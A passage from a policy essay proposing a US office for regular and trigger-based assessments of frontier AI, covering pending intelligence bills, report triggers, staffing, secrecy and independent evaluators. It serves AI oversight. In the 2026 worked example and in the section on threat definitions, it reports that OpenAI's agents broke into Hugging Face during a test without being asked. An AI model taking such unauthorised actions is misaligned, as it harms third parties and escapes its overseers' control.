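| 708 | Briefing on research into what happens when hostile AI systems interact with the agencies' own | Once, within 180 days of enactment |
| 709 | Assessment of the risks of an AI export or international agreement | At least 90 days before the government grants the licence or joins the agreement |

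None of these is a regular assessment of what frontier models can do. The only recurring report covers the agencies' own plans.

The export assessment is the closest to an ad hoc report because an upcoming decision triggers it, so officials should receive the judgement in time to use it. But the bill, read literally, requires a comprehensive analysis before every licence for the chips, chipmaking equipment and model weights it covers. The depleted National Intelligence Council would coordinate this work, and its drafters would probably copy text from one assessment to the next. A standing estimate for each importing country, with a short supplement for each licence, would require less work.

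The bill would also give outside researchers subsidised use of a secure test-bed at the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center. They could test unreleased models there if the developers agreed, and the NSA could restrict publication only to protect classified or proprietary information. But the bill directs the centre to use resources provided under Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

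The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains that the bill would write the analytic standards in Directive 203 into law, so a Director acting alone could no longer drop them. The bill would also narrow the legal definition of "national intelligence" to intelligence involving foreign threats. The narrower definition could help protect Americans from domestic spying, but it could also make assessing models built by American companies harder for the Director to justify.

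According to the House Intelligence Committee, the House bill would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, expand the NSA's AI centre and strengthen requirements to share information about AI threats and safety. The committee's summary mentions no regular assessment of frontier models. The committee does promise significantly more money for the agencies to use these models, but Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* found no further details of this funding in the unclassified text.

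The Senate committee sent its intelligence bill to the full Senate on 20 May 2026, and the House committee approved its own by voice vote on 20 July, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Last year's intelligence bill became law as part of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), and this year's may follow the same route. In mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass the new defence bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The intelligence bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers and could write different bills.

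Congress also has to decide which committee would read regular reports on AI and follow up on them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of October, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

### An illustrative design

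The following design only illustrates how the parts of older assessment systems could work together for AI. It assumes a small office that issues a quarterly report, ad hoc reports and a yearly review. The office is assumed to be American because most frontier developers are.

The quarterly report comes out on the last day of January, April, July and October and covers information up to the end of the previous month. It contains the newest models' results on a fixed set of tests, with the date, number of attempts and type of access for each result. It also includes a growth rate and about a dozen forecasts, each with a probability and a deadline. A table shows which judgements have changed and why.

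An ad hoc report is due within ten days of the office learning that one of four triggers has occurred. The quarterly report prepares for each one:

| Trigger | What the quarterly report sets in advance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A model passes a test that no model had passed | A short list of such tests and what counts as passing | Some dangers have no test |
| A result falls outside the last report's stated range | A range for each measured quantity | Some results will fall outside by chance |
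| A developer declares that a model has reached a danger threshold, or that it cannot rule this out | Each developer's thresholds | Developers may avoid saying so |
| An AI system causes a real-world incident, or the office loses access | The kinds of incident that count and the access each developer provides | The office may not hear about an incident |

Some results will fall outside their expected ranges by chance. Suppose the office tracks 20 quantities and receives three new results for each in a quarter. If each range should contain 90 per cent of results, about 6 of the 60 will fall outside even if nothing has changed. The office could repeat those tests and report a change only if the second result also fell outside the range on the same side. Chance would then cause about 0.3 reports a quarter, or roughly one a year.

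A developer might avoid making a declaration that would trigger a government report. The office could therefore ask every developer, each quarter, to report each of its thresholds as reached, not ruled out, ruled out or not assessed. A developer that wanted to avoid disclosure would have to answer falsely or refuse to answer, and the next report would list any refusal.

Once a trigger occurs, testers have five days to repeat the test or question the developer. Drafters then write a report of about two pages, which the participating agencies review before the director approves it on the tenth day. The report must identify the changed judgement, give the old and new probabilities, and explain what the office still does not know. If the review finds no significant change, the office says so in a dated note.

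People who did not write the reports should carry out the yearly review. The GAO could do it, since it has already reviewed a national estimate and tested AI platforms. It would score the forecasts, count the false alarms, and look for important events that no trigger caught. It would need several years of forecasts to judge calibration. If the office gave 20 forecasts a probability of 70 per cent, anywhere from 10 to 18 would usually come true even if the office were perfectly calibrated. The GAO could still recommend new triggers after the first year.

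### Staff, dissents and secrecy

The office could start with about 30 permanent staff, close to the size of the Office of National Estimates' professional staff. They might include 12 assessors, 10 testers, 4 people who follow incidents and deal with developers, and 4 who handle security and records. At an assumed $300,000 per person, including overheads, they would cost $9 million a year, almost as much as CAISI's whole allocation. The office would therefore need CAISI, the NSA and the federally funded research centres to do most of the large tests, and its own testers would mainly check the results.

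A few specialists on loan would join the permanent staff. The director would serve a fixed term, and the president would have to give Congress written reasons for removing the director early.

Any participating agency or research centre could print a dissent of up to 200 words, with its own probability, next to the judgement it disputed. The director could do the same, which McCone could not do in 1962. Developers would have two days to correct factual errors and could add a short reply, but they could not change or block a judgement.

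The drafters would write the classified and public versions together, and both would contain the same main judgements and probabilities. Intelligence about foreign programmes and details that could help an attacker would go only into the classified version. If the office had to withhold a whole judgement, it would note the omission in the public version. The office could delay a public report for up to 30 days while a company fixed a weakness, but officials and the congressional committees would still receive the classified version on time.

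Some readers would try to guess what the office had withheld, and a false rumour might harm a company. That risk seems smaller than the risk that the office would publish a more comforting judgement than its secret one without disclosing the difference.

### The design applied to 2026

Five events from 2026 show how the schedule would have worked. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a UK AI Security Institute test that simulates an attack on a company's network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. On 1 September, it declared that the model had.

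The table compares the design with an annual report delivered on 1 February 2027, when the next Annual Threat Assessment is due.

| Event | Annual report | Quarterly report | Ad hoc report | Already public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First completion of the network test, April | 9 to 10 months later | 31 July, 3 to 4 months later | Within 10 days | Yes, the same month |
| 6 of 10 attempts, May | 8 to 9 months later | 31 July, 2 to 3 months later | None for this result alone | Yes, the same month |
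| Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI traced to its agents on 20 July | 196 days later | 31 October, 103 days later | By 30 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| "Cannot rule out" statement, 7 August | 178 days later | 31 October, 85 days later | By 17 August | Yes, the same day |
| "Critical" declaration, 1 September | 153 days later | 31 October, 60 days later | By 11 September | Yes, the same day |

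Ad hoc reports would have arrived months before reports on either schedule, but anyone following the news already knew the basic facts. The ad hoc reports would have been useful mainly for explaining what those facts meant. In April, for example, officials needed to know whether the simulated network had people defending it, as many real ones do, and how much the result should change the government's view of the danger to companies.

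The apparent doubling in May, from 3 successes in 10 attempts to 6, was weak statistical evidence of a real improvement. Three successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, a range that includes the later result. If the two versions were equally capable, a difference at least this large would appear about 37 per cent of the time. Testers would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise from 30 to 60 per cent.

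The Hugging Face attack shows a problem with the quarterly cut-off. The ad hoc report would have been due on 30 July. The next day, the office would have published a quarterly report that left out the attack because it used information only up to 30 June. The office should therefore attach any recent ad hoc reports to the front of each quarterly edition. The first report on the attack would also have had little detail. OpenAI and outside investigators did not publish detailed accounts until 26 August, and the office would then have had to revise its report.

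Ten days would also have been too long in September, because OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, eight days before the report on its declaration would have been due. But the August statement would already have led to a report 17 days before the release began. The design would be better if it included a one-paragraph notice on the day a trigger occurs, so that officials know a review is under way.

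Several triggers close together could overload a small office. If OpenAI's notice to Australia about the Medicare access also counted as a trigger, the office would have had four reports due between 30 July and 20 September. It could treat the second Astra report as an amendment to the first, much as the US agencies amend earlier reports by sending memorandums to holders.

This is not a fair test of the triggers, because anyone writing them after the events can make them fit. They also miss some important developments. None clearly covers a measurement that has become unreliable, such as METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. They clearly cover the AI companies' discoveries about cryptography only if the office had already listed a suitable test. The director should therefore be able to start a review for any reason.

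### Where the comparison with intelligence fits badly

Most intelligence agencies assess foreign governments, but most frontier developers are American companies with legal rights, customers and lobbyists. A mistaken public judgement could lose a company a lot of business, and secret collection on it would threaten civil liberties. The office would therefore have to rely on voluntary agreements and reporting laws rather than spying. Like the IAEA, it would have a problem when it was refused access, which only a law requiring access could solve.

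The usual definition of a threat, a capability combined with an intention, is also harder to apply to frontier AI. Analysts can study the aims of a government that owns a missile, but millions of people with different aims can use a released model. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents broke into the company during a test, although no one had asked them to attack it. Assessors need to consider how a model behaves on its own as well as what its users want.

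AI capabilities are easier to test directly than most subjects of intelligence. Analysts who disagreed about Soviet missiles in 1961, for example, could not test one themselves. But a testing laboratory alone would not be enough for AI, because a test shows only what a model did under particular conditions. Officials also want to know whether criminals will achieve the same result against a defended network, what an untested foreign model can do, and how much will change in the next year. Answering those questions requires estimates as well as tests. An office that does both should publish its measurements separately from its judgements, so that readers can accept a test result while disagreeing about its importance.

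Models also change much faster than weapons. A missile may stay in service for decades, whereas the two results on the British network test came from different versions of one model, a month apart. To compare editions, the office would have to record the exact version it tested and keep access to older ones. When it introduced a harder test, it would need to run the old and new tests side by side for at least one edition. It should do this before models pass the old test nearly every time, because the old test can't measure progress after that.

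The most serious difference may be that the government assessing AI also promotes it. Nguyen describes the United States as one of the industry's largest customers, and Clayton's two jobs already create this kind of conflict. Officials in this position may prefer to hear that the models are safe.

Intelligence agencies have had similar conflicts of interest. The Air Force, for example, predicted a large Soviet bomber force while asking for American bombers. Those conflicts usually raised estimates of the threat, while promoting an industry would probably lower them. An assessment office also has a reason to exaggerate, since alarming findings could bring it more staff and money. Printed dissents, a public version and outside scoring would make either bias easier to notice but would not remove it. The office should at least be outside any department that buys, promotes or regulates AI.

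### The case for independent or international assessment

Some critics may think that no design can make a government a reliable judge of an industry it supports, and they can cite the halt in CAISI's public reports. An independent evaluator such as METR can keep publishing against an administration's wishes. International bodies may also be more credible abroad. Hickok argues that very few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them.

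These bodies have weaknesses too. METR needs developers' consent to test their unreleased models, and sometimes to publish its conclusions. Bengio's group cannot assess a model that only its developer has seen. An international inspectorate could have more authority, but the IAEA's experience with Iran shows that a government can easily stop inspections and that member states may be slow to respond. None of these bodies can routinely compare its findings with secret intelligence about foreign AI programmes or attempted thefts.

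The choice between a government office and an independent evaluator depends largely on whether access remains voluntary. If developers can refuse everyone, an independent evaluator may see as much as a government office and be freer to publish. A law requiring developers to provide models and incident records could let a government office see far more, although it could also give an independent body the same access.

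The two approaches can be combined. Congress could require the office to share its test results with a second assessor, such as the British institute or an independent American organisation, under rules that protect secrets. The second assessor would publish its own probabilities for the same forecasts. If the American office later stopped publishing or softened a judgement, readers could still consult the second assessment. The second assessor would need to run some tests of its own, because two assessors relying on the same tests could make the same mistake.
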